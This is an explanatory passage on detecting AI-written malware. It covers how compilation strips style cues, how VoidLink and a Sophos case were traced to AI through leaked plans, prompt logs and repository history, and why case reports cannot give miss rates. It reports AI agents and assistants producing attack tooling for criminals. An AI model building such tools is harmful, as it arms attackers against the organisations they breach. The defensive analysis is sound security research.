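Investigators can often recognise AI-written scripts by their style, but many of those signs disappear when a developer compiles the code. Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security explains in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026) that compilation removes comments. In her current job, Kaye had not, as far as she knew, analysed any malware written entirely by AI. Check Point Research also warns in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) that AI's role is often invisible in finished malware.

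The best-documented cases therefore depend on other evidence. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a set of attack tools with more than 88,000 lines of code. An AI agent produced it in under a week, following plans that would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. Researchers established this by recovering the source code and the plans, which matched closely. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* reports that Talos has learned about other attackers' use of AI from prompt logs left on computers. Novices were producing buggy malware with AI's help.

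Sophos had similarly direct evidence of AI involvement in the remote-control tool. The developer had kept its source code in a public repository whose history listed a Claude account as a contributor. The attacker entered the company through a device that Sophos did not monitor, but behavioural detection flagged the tool when it reached a monitored computer. This supports Unit 42's view that existing methods can catch AI-written malware, although they cannot do so on machines where they are not installed.

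If the developer had kept the repository private, Sophos might have recorded the tool as ordinary malware. AI-written malware can therefore be missing from these reports even when a security product detects it. Careful developers are less likely to leave evidence of AI use, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless developers.

Case reports can show that attackers use AI to build working malware and how defenders caught particular examples. They cannot provide a miss rate, which also requires counting the malware that nobody caught at the time. A vendor could estimate part of that number by recording every program its products allowed to run, then checking a year later which ones other companies had identified as malicious. Avllazagaj and colleagues labeled their 2018 traces with delayed checks of this kind. The method would still leave out malware that nobody ever identified, and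 a separate miss rate for AI-written malware would require evidence of authorship, which many finished programs do not contain.
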